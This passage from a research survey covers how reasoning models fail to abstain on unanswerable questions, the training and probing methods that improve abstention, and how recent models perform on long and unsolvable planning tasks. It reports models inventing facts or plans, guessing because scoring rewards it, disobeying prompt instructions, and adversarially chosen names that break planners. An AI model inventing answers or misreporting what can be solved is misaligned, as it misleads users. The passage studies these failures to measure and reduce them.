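To see whether more reasoning would help, the researchers cut off s1.1's trace after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the token budget. Abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K school word problems and fell on UMWP, a separate collection of unanswerable word problems. The R1 Distill model followed the same trend. Raising o1's "reasoning effort" setting gave mixed results, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model. Arcuschin and colleagues did see a similar pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose responses mentioned a lack of information less often when it had a larger budget.

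When the judge read the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the models went on to give definite answers. These doubts are only weak evidence that the models had found the flaw in a question, because counting them as abstentions also lowered precision. This was especially true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. If a model doubts nearly every question, its doubts are of little use in identifying the unanswerable ones.

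Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, that listed the situations in which a model should not answer. Both kinds of model then abstained more, with little drop in precision. At least some of the failures therefore came from how the model interpreted its task. The prompts in the o1 experiments asked only for a plan, which would have made this kind of failure worse.

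### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and measured how often each model declined to answer before and after. On all three test sets, all four models declined less often after training, a drop the researchers call a "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards.

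Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the prompt can't explain the invented answers. However, the scoring accepted only that phrase in the required format, so a model that explained a question's flaw in other words got no credit.

The remedy was to replace a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward "I don't know" on those. On answerable problems, only a correct answer earned the reward. The table gives each score after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training with the unanswerable problems added:

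| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unanswerable questions declined* | | | | |
| Altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| UMWP word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Factual questions (SelfAware) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| *Answerable problems solved* | | | | |
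| GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models became much more likely to decline unanswerable problems, with a modest loss of accuracy. The largest losses are on the AMC set, but these figures are probably noisy because the set has only 40 problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost ten points there without learning to decline. That model did learn to decline when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%.

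Shi and colleagues consider the result on factual questions the most impressive, since the models had trained only on mathematics. They take it to mean that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The test doesn't establish this, because its only answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored 100% on the factual questions, all of which were unanswerable.

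Establishing which problems were unanswerable was also hard. OpenAI's o3-mini altered the original problems to make them unanswerable, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of the alterations in a sample correct. Their agreement with each other was only moderate, even after they discussed their disagreements (the final Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52). The researchers checked the test problems by hand, but roughly one in eight of the unanswerable training problems may have been faulty. Blocksworld problems don't require this kind of judgment because there is an exact criterion for whether they are solvable.

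Some of the altered problems contradict themselves, which makes them more like an impossible planning goal. In one, a polynomial has to equal 1 at the points 1, 4 and so on up to 3n − 1, and 0 at the points 2, 5 and so on up to 3n − 2. Counting in threes from 1 leads to 3n − 2, not 3n − 1, so the polynomial would have to equal both 1 and 0 at the same point. A good mathematician might well assume a misprint, correct it and answer the intended question. The refusal rates combine contradictory problems with problems that lack necessary facts, so they don't show which kind of flaw the models learned to notice.

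### When guessing pays

In ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this point about tests in general, comparing language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer scores nothing.

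Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than 0 exactly when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, so it ranks higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first still scores 60, but the second averages 40 because it gains 10 points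 from lucky guesses and loses 30 from wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give some. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't change much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, for example by asking the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. One could then check whether the model's behaviour changes with the threshold, as it should.

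*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also covers pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns to predict text. A fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the paper's estimate is that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Reasoning can't recover a date that the model never learned, but it can fix other errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model R1, which spells the word out, counts letters reliably.

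The results of Shi and colleagues fit the incentive account well, since ordinary rewards made the models guess and rewards for declining to answer largely reversed this. Tülu 3's early decline on questions with missing context fits less well, because that training stage taught the model to imitate example answers and didn't score answers as right or wrong.

### Why the rule changes when nothing is right

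The proof that guessing is best assumes that some answer would score 1 and that abstaining always scores 0. An unsolvable planning task breaks one of these assumptions. If the scoring program accepts only valid plans, every response scores 0, and inventing a plan is no better than abstaining. If the program also accepts "no plan exists", that answer is correct and earns the full point. Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't by itself discourage a model from recognising an impossible task.

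What matters more is whether training contains such tasks at all. Let *s* be the chance, given everything the model has worked out, that a task is solvable, and let *p* now be the chance that the model finds a valid plan if there is one. Under right-or-wrong grading, returning a plan earns *sp* on average and claiming that none exists earns 1 − s. The claim pays when

s < 1 / (1 + p)

If every training task is solvable, s is always 1 and saying that a task is unsolvable is never rewarded. A model trained this way may learn to always give an answer, and do so even when a task has no solution. This is a plausible explanation of o1's invented plans, but OpenAI hasn't published what o1 was trained on.

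If answers are graded only as right or wrong, adding unsolvable tasks would encourage models to falsely claim that hard problems are impossible. To maximize its score, a model that solves 98% of solvable tasks, as o1-preview did on short Blocksworld problems, should claim impossibility only when it thinks a task has less than about a 51% chance of being solvable. For a model that solves 24%, o1-preview's rate on the longer problems, the threshold is 81%, so it would score higher by calling a task impossible even when it believed the task was probably solvable. A penalty for false claims of impossibility and a separate option to say "I couldn't find a plan" could prevent this.

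### Do the models notice the problem?

The incentive account allows for a model that sees the flaw in a question and answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often happens. The study tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the altered competition problems from Shi and colleagues. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to say "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

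When they failed, the models either invented the missing information and gave an answer, or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often returning repeatedly to the same doubt. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 28% of responses to the unanswerable test problems were invented answers and 55% never reached a conclusion. So a low abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of invention. The test method also matters, because forcing an answer after a fixed reasoning budget, as AbstentionBench does, can turn unfinished reasoning into a definite answer.

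Liu and colleagues looked in two ways for signs that models recognize when a question is unanswerable. They first interrupted the reasoning trace at natural stopping points and asked for an immediate answer. Models said "I don't know" at one of these points in more than half of the cases where they had kept reasoning without reaching a conclusion, but less often where they had eventually invented an answer. When the researchers instead asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason. This is weak evidence that the models had already recognized the problem, because the prompt told them the question was unanswerable.

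They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. At each token, the probe converted a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the trace so far. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

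The activations therefore contain information about whether the question has an answer, but it is harder to say whether the model "knows" this. By the end of a trace, the model has often written that something seems to be missing, and the probe may be detecting the effects of that text. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in choosing its answer. Liu and colleagues found that the models assigned lower confidence to "I don't know" in the cases where they went on to fail. A weak suspicion outweighed by a tendency to answer fits this evidence better than the title's word "knowingly".

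Their remedy uses the probe during reasoning. The first stage watches the activations and estimates, at the end of each segment of the trace, how likely it is that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the second stage inserts an instruction saying that information may be missing and that the model must not guess, and lets it finish early. On 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, the results were as follows:

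| | Declined to answer | Declined with the correct reason | Solved answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 14.4% → 53.2% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 19.4% → 61.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 33.5% → 62.7% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 41.9% → 64.4% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 48.2% → 69.0% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

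The losses on answerable problems are small enough to be due to chance. The middle column shows that the models gave the right reason for most of their new refusals. On UMWP, the gains ranged from 7 to 30 percentage points.

When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B finish early without the inserted instruction, the share of invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%. Cutting a trace short can stop a model from repeating the same reasoning, but the model must still respond and may well invent an answer.

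### Reconstructing the question from the trace

A probe needs access to a model's activations and labelled questions to train on. The method in *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses only text. It is based on the idea that a model that answers an unanswerable question has in effect answered a different one. For example, if the model invents the dog's weight, its reasoning fits a question that states the weight.

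In their method, trace inversion, the model writes its reasoning and then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original question. One measures the similarity of the two texts numerically, another asks the language model to compare them, and the third uses a model built to detect unsupported claims. The system abstains from answering if at least two checks find a mismatch.

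Gourabathina and colleagues tested trace inversion on nine datasets and four open models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations, with an average gain of 8.7% over the best competitor. On UMWP, gpt-oss-120b made the right decision about whether to abstain 77.8% of the time with trace inversion, compared with 61.4% with the next best method.

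Only three of the datasets contain unanswerable questions. On the others, the method is supposed to abstain when the model's answer would be wrong, so much of the gain comes from catching ordinary mistakes. The score combines needless refusals with missed ones, so a higher score doesn't show how many correct answers the system withheld. Each question takes three rounds of prompting, which makes the method slower and more expensive than asking for an answer directly.

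This study did not test trace inversion on planning tasks, but the method might catch a model that changes the goal. If o1 had reasoned throughout as though "on" meant "somewhere above", the reconstructed task might have differed from the original. The method would be less useful against a model that copied an impossible goal correctly and then made an illegal move, because the reconstructed task would match the original.

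### Rewarding a model for stopping

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, from six families, with their instruction-tuned counterparts. Even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned models. The result of AbstentionBench's main comparison thus holds across more pairs than the original two, though the models are again open and fairly small.

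The researchers also tested people and analysed responses from 83 of the participants. These participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable questions. The first mention that something was missing came within about the first quarter of the reasoning trace, so much of the rest may have been wasted.

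The new reward penalises that waste. If a trace has *n* sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 of its trace and correctly abstains. It earns a reward of 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40 and about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12. It could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers checked and found that the models mostly shortened the trace instead.

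Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Traces became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points. They report the average gain in abstention as 14.7% in their abstract and as 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points, in their results. A simpler penalty on length shortened the traces further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

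A reward for correctness alone, with no penalty for length, also improved abstention, with a loss of only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and declining to answer those counted as correct. This agrees with the results of Shi and colleagues and suggests that the unanswerable examples accounted for much of the improvement, while the efficiency term mainly saved tokens. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so it is uncertain how well the improvement would carry over to other kinds of question. Neither group trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the amount of such training a model needs evidently varies. A tenth of the training data was enough for Qwen2.5-7B but did almost nothing for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

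## Newer models on plans of hundreds of steps, 2025 to 2026

Training on unanswerable questions changes how often a model declines to answer, but writing long plans for solvable tasks is a separate ability, and it improved quickly. In 2024, o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of the Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. By late 2025, reasoning models were writing valid plans of several hundred steps.

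Progress varied widely between domains. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 competition problems from five domains. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did best, each solving 63.4%. Both did well at stacking blocks and running a lift but badly at Barman, where a robot bartender can fill only clean, empty glasses, and Tidybot, where robots tidy a house. Claude without extended reasoning solved 58.1%, so reasoning added only about five percentage points. o1 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two of the problems, so at most two of those conclusions can have been right.

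### 360 new tasks in eight domains

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the best evidence of progress on long plans. The study was first posted in November 2025 and later extended to newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Many of these tasks are far larger than those in PlanBench. For example, the Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

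Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The prompt contained the task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. VAL checked the answers, and a plan of any length counted if it was valid. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test. For comparison they ran LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on one processor core with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

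| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best conventional planner when the tasks used ordinary names, but 3 fewer when random strings replaced those names. Each task was attempted only once, so a second run could reverse these small margins.

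After the renaming, R1's score fell by about two-fifths and GPT-5's by a quarter, but the two Gemini models' scores fell by only 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in four domains. In Blocksworld, for example, it solved 28 tasks instead of 21. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved, so perhaps it worked through them more carefully. Its total still fell because it did much worse in two other domains.

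Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the study, so as of October 2026 the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Can language models plan?

In 2024 the Arizona State group published a position paper whose title began "LLMs can't plan". According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), the group argued that language models can support planning but can't produce correct plans on their own, because they have no internal model of the world.

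This no longer holds as a general claim about language models. Memory can't explain the new results, because the tasks were new and the models still solved many of them when the names were replaced with random strings. The models had no tools, and VAL rejects plans that look right but don't work.

Luck isn't a good explanation either. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 1,729-step plan about once in 35 million attempts. To have an even chance, it would need to get about 99.96% of steps right. GPT-5 may have been lucky to finish its longest plan, but even a one-in-a-hundred chance would require an error rate below 0.3% per step. o1-preview's error rate on the long Blocksworld problems was at least 3.5% per step, so it would complete a 200-step plan less than once in a thousand attempts.

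A narrower version of the claim still holds. A language model alone is neither sound nor complete as a planner, meaning that it can return invalid plans and can miss a plan when one exists. Adding VAL makes the combination sound, because VAL rejects the invalid plans. The combination is still not complete, since GPT-5 produced no valid plan for 155 of the 360 tasks.

### Where the models still fail

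The results by domain are much less even than the totals:

| Domain | LAMA's longest plan | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1,194 steps | 28/45 | 21/45 | 12/45 |
| Childsnack (make sandwiches for children with allergies) | 252 | 18/45 | 38/45 | 33/45 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor in a pattern) | 62 | 10/45 | 10/45 | 3/45 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 1,438 | 45/45 | 35/45 | 28/45 |
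| Rovers (vehicles collect samples and take images) | 1,194 | 34/45 | 14/45 | 10/45 |
| Sokoban | 860 | 21/45 | 15/45 | 7/45 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 21 | 15/45 | 45/45 | 38/45 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 212 | 33/45 | 27/45 | 21/45 |

GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall only because it did much better in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 of 270 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122.

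Spanner exposes a weakness in LAMA's method. The agent walks towards a gate and can't turn back, and each spanner works only once, so the agent should pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA guides its search with a simplified version of the task in which facts never become false, so one spanner can tighten every nut and the guidance doesn't favour picking up more. A model that understands the story can avoid this mistake, but GPT-5 also solved 38 of the Spanner tasks with random strings, so understanding the story can't be the whole explanation.

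Newer models fail most clearly on Rovers, where they raised the best score only from 14 to 16, less than half of LAMA's 34. They may do badly because each rover has its own routes and equipment, so a solver has to keep many similar facts apart. In Sokoban, where a careless push can't be undone, GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks with ordinary names and seven when random strings replaced the names.

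Cost also remains a disadvantage, though a smaller one than in 2024. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100. If that covers both versions of the 360 tasks, each attempt cost about 14 cents, compared with 42 cents for o1-preview on PlanBench's much easier Blocksworld problems. R1 cost about a cent per attempt, but it needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, while LAMA used 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory and one processor core.

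The scores don't measure whether any of these models can recognise an unsolvable task. Corrêa and colleagues don't state that all 360 tasks have solutions. Those that LAMA or a model solved do, but some of the others may not. The prompt asked for a plan, so an answer of "no plan exists" would have counted as a failure even if it was true. A model could therefore have matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 even if it invented a plan for every unsolvable task it was given.

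### Names chosen to mislead

Misleading names can be harder for a model than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared random English words with names that another language model had learned to choose so that planning would fail. They used Blocksworld and two easy tasks in a grid world, where an agent has to reach an object or use a key to open a door. A conventional solver confirmed that the renamed tasks still had solutions. These are the success rates with a plain prompt:

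| | Original names | Random words | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek R1* | | | |
| Reach an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| *o4-mini* | | | |
| Reach an object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

R1's score on the simplest task fell from near-perfect to under a third with misleading names, although random words had barely affected it. So a model may not be working from the rules alone even if random names barely lower its score. The Gemini models' small drops came from random strings, and Obadinma and Zhu didn't test those models with misleading names, so it is unknown whether they share R1's weakness.

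An inability to work out what the names meant doesn't fully explain the models' failures. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name in the grid world, it recovered most of them, and it did about as well on the vocabularies it had failed to plan with as on the others. It then planned well with its own translations, so it was much better at using a translation than GPT-4, which had gained little from a complete key to the Mystery vocabulary. But R1 didn't reliably translate the names when the prompt asked only for a plan.

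On the object-reaching task, R1 used words such as "wait" about 34 times per trace when the misleading vocabulary didn't stop it from solving problems, and about 4 times when it did. In the second case, R1 may have missed its errors or been unable to say what was wrong. The difference was smaller in Blocksworld, where the counts were 68 and 43.

These results describe a worst case, because the names were found by searching for ones that made models fail. A real planning task is unlikely to have such names by accident. With up to three rounds of feedback from a program that checked its plan, R1 improved from 33% to 76% on the misleading Blocksworld tasks, but only from 14% to 27% on the locked door.

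### Long plans that repeat a routine

Plan length alone does not determine which tasks models fail. GPT-5 solved 35 of the 45 Miconic tasks, where plans can exceed a thousand steps. In Floortile, GPT-5 and LAMA each solved ten tasks. GPT-5 solved three that LAMA couldn't, so it must have missed three that LAMA solved, and LAMA's plans for those three had at most 62 steps.

LAMA's plan lengths can mislead because they cover only the tasks that LAMA solved. The largest Floortile tasks have 899 tiles, and painting each tile takes an action, so their plans must be far longer than 62 steps. Length may explain many of the failures on those tasks, but it can't explain the three failures on short tasks, since the same model finished a plan of 1,729 steps elsewhere.

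Miconic and Floortile differ mainly in whether completing one part of the task can make another harder. In Miconic, a lift can serve passengers one at a time by going to each passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. This takes at most four actions per passenger, or 1,880 for the largest task in the set, and serving one passenger never makes it harder to serve the next. A solver only has to repeat the routine and keep track of which passengers it has served. In Floortile, a robot can't cross a tile it has already painted. Painting tiles in the wrong order can cut it off from the rest of the floor, so a solver has to consider later tiles before painting an early one.

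Bohnet and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, varied this kind of interference within Blocksworld. They tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and asked whether its plans were as short as possible. In their main experiment, the goal is a tower built from chosen blocks that start in separate towers. If *d(b)* is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*, and *k* is the number of goal blocks, the shortest plan has

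C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(k − 1)

actions. Each block in the way costs two actions to move to the table, and each goal block except the bottom one costs two to put in place. Their smallest example with 50 blocks asks for block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks sit on the first and three on the second, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. At about 25 goal blocks, LAMA, a conventional planner, began to fail or return plans that were longer than necessary. A second conventional planner, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

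The result shows that Gemini can find the formula's recipe and carry it out for hundreds of steps, which o1-preview couldn't do with 20 blocks. It doesn't show that Gemini can solve the NP-hard problem of finding a shortest Blocksworld plan, because these tasks leave out the deadlocks that make the problem hard. The goal blocks start in separate towers, so clearing one never interferes with clearing another, and a short program could apply the recipe directly.

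When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's rate of valid plans stayed at about 58%, but its rate of optimal plans fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans took 25% to 35% more steps than necessary. It makes sense that interference made the plans longer but not invalid, because a solver in this domain can always put a block on the table and continue. In Floortile or Sokoban, the same kind of oversight can make the goal impossible to reach.

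Even in the easier experiment, 58% of Gemini's plans were valid and 21% were optimal, so nearly two-thirds of the valid plans were longer than necessary. This also weakens Bohnet and colleagues' claim that Gemini goes straight from perfect plans to complete failure. They cite the earlier study as evidence that models solved Blocksworld tasks with 477 blocks and plans of 1,194 steps, but those figures are the size of the largest task in the set and the length of LAMA's longest plan.

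Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the optimal plan, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the plans grew. This is consistent with tracing each tower and clearing it from the top, since searching through alternatives would normally take more and more work per step. Google's summaries of the reasoning traces also describe the model listing the blocks above each goal block and then removing them in order. The failed attempts tended to use the most tokens, so the model may have been running into a limit on how long it could reason.

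### Eight tiles and a gap

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) appeared in the same month as the first version of the eight-domain study and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. Any solvable position can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

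The models tried 50 random puzzles without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt explained a search method and gave worked examples, but only about 8% when the prompt contained just the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all three prompts. It usually failed by sliding a tile that wasn't next to the gap, which means it had lost track of the board.

In the final experiment, a program kept track of the board for the model. At each step, it showed the model the current board and the legal moves, asked for one move, and made it, up to a limit of 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in all 50 attempts. GPT-5-mini usually reached the move limit after making little progress. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places.

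Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. However, their program also took away memory that the models need between moves. Each answer had to be one number, and the next request contained only the new board, the legal moves and the previous move. If GPT-5-Thinking worked out a full solution in its trace, it could play only the first move before starting again. It also couldn't see which boards it had already visited, although returning to any of them ended the attempt.

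The instruction made loops more likely still. It asked for the move that made the most progress towards the goal. A natural measure of progress is the Manhattan distance, the total number of squares that the tiles have to travel to their places. Suppose that the top row reads 3, 1, 2 and everything else is in place, with the gap at the bottom right:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
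| 7 | 8 | |

The distance is 4, and the only legal moves are to slide the 6 down or the 8 to the right. Both move a tile out of its correct place and raise the distance to 5. After the 8 moves, the next choices are the 5, the 7 and the 8 again. Moving the 5 or the 7 raises the distance to 6, while moving the 8 back lowers it to 4. A solver that goes by this distance will therefore want to undo its last move. The prompt said not to, but the models often disobeyed. (Without undoing a move at some point, it takes at least twelve moves to return to an earlier board.)

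To solve the puzzle, a player has to disturb the finished rows on purpose and restore them several moves later. The player must choose these moves together, which the one-move format makes difficult. The two copies of Gemini that took turns at Tower of Hanoi had a similar problem.

Letting the models retry from the last valid board worked much better. After a failed attempt, the model received that board, an explanation of the error and the length of the shortest solution, and was asked for a whole sequence of moves again. With up to three such retries, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Gemini reached 18% with retries from the restored board and no explanation. So an accurate board does help when the model can write several moves at once. The results don't show how much of GPT-5-Thinking's improvement came from the board and how much from the other information or the extra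 attempts.

The total failure with one move at a time was also only a small drop from the results with the plain prompt, which was similar. With the plain prompt, GPT-5-Thinking had solved 8% of the puzzles, and Gemini and Llama had solved almost none.

The two studies of November 2025 disagree much less if the one-move experiment is set aside. In the 8-puzzle, every tile has to pass through the same gap, so almost every move disturbs something else. The most similar domains in the larger study are Sokoban and Floortile, where GPT-5 solved 33% and 22% of the tasks, in line with its 30% on the 8-puzzle. The 8-puzzle study also used stricter scoring. It counted a list of moves as a failure if the same board appeared twice, while VAL accepts a detour as long as the plan reaches the goal.

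The amount of reasoning also shows that a plan's length has little to do with its difficulty. GPT-5-Thinking's successful attempts with feedback used about 75,000 tokens on puzzles whose shortest solutions averaged 21 moves, or roughly 3,600 tokens per move. Gemini 3 Pro used 47 per step on separate towers of blocks. The models differ and the larger figure includes failed first attempts, but those differences are unlikely to explain a more than seventyfold gap.

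### Choosing one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that failures like these occur because step-by-step reasoning works like a greedy policy. Such a policy scores each action *a* available in state *s* and takes the one with the highest score, û(s, a), without examining where it leads.

They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. If the score ranks action *a* above action *b*, one can construct a world where *a* leads to a dead end worth nothing and *b* leads to a reward of any size. The greedy policy gets nothing, while a policy that looks one step further can take the reward. The proof is sound, but the world is designed to make the score wrong, and a policy that looks only one step ahead would also fail if the trap were placed deeper. Experiments are needed to test whether real tasks contain many such traps.

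Most of the experiments used question answering on a graph of facts, where an agent has to follow the right links from one fact to another. The graph included planted links that looked promising but led nowhere useful. An agent that chose one step at a time took such a link at the first step 55.6% of the time, and it recovered after its first error in 5.4% of cases. Keeping several candidate paths at once didn't help it avoid these links. For an agent that simulated a few steps ahead before each choice, the rates were 23.6% and 22.4%. The full method, which compares simulated paths and uses their outcomes to revise the value of the first action, improved them to 17.8% and 29.7%.

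Forcing the correct first step made all the strategies perform about equally well, and forcing the bad one made them all fail. This is good evidence that early choices caused most of the difference between the strategies on these tasks. The result also fits the 8-puzzle experiment with one move per request, where the prompt in effect asked for a greedy choice.

The explanation fits reasoning models less well when they can write a whole plan. The main experiments used Llama and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models. A reasoning model can back out of a bad choice in its trace before it answers, so it doesn't have to choose greedily. If it had to, its valid plans for Sokoban would be very hard to explain.

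One of Wang and colleagues' own results supports this objection. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by issuing a series of commands, their method succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search program.

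## Impossible tasks given to planners and agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, but its prompt asked only for a plan. Many later tests let the model answer that no solution exists. Their detection rates range from under 10% to over 99%, depending largely on the model and how hard it was to see that a task was impossible.

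### Permission to answer "unsolvable"

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks in five domains, ten of them unsolvable. The models read each task in plain English, while a hidden PDDL version determined which actions were legal and whether a plan existed. Three domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls. The two new ones involve assigning network traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Each unsolvable task is a small change to a solvable one. In one case the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city, and in another they lowered a server's capacity below its required load.

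In the offline setting, a model had to return either a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE. In the online setting, it acted one step at a time through a set of tools. It could check the current state before any action or end the attempt by declaring the task unsolvable. An illegal action also ended the attempt immediately. The researchers tried six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, each with four models.

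The models identified the task as unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). They wrongly identified a solvable task as unsolvable, an error called false abstention, in one of 1,440 episodes.

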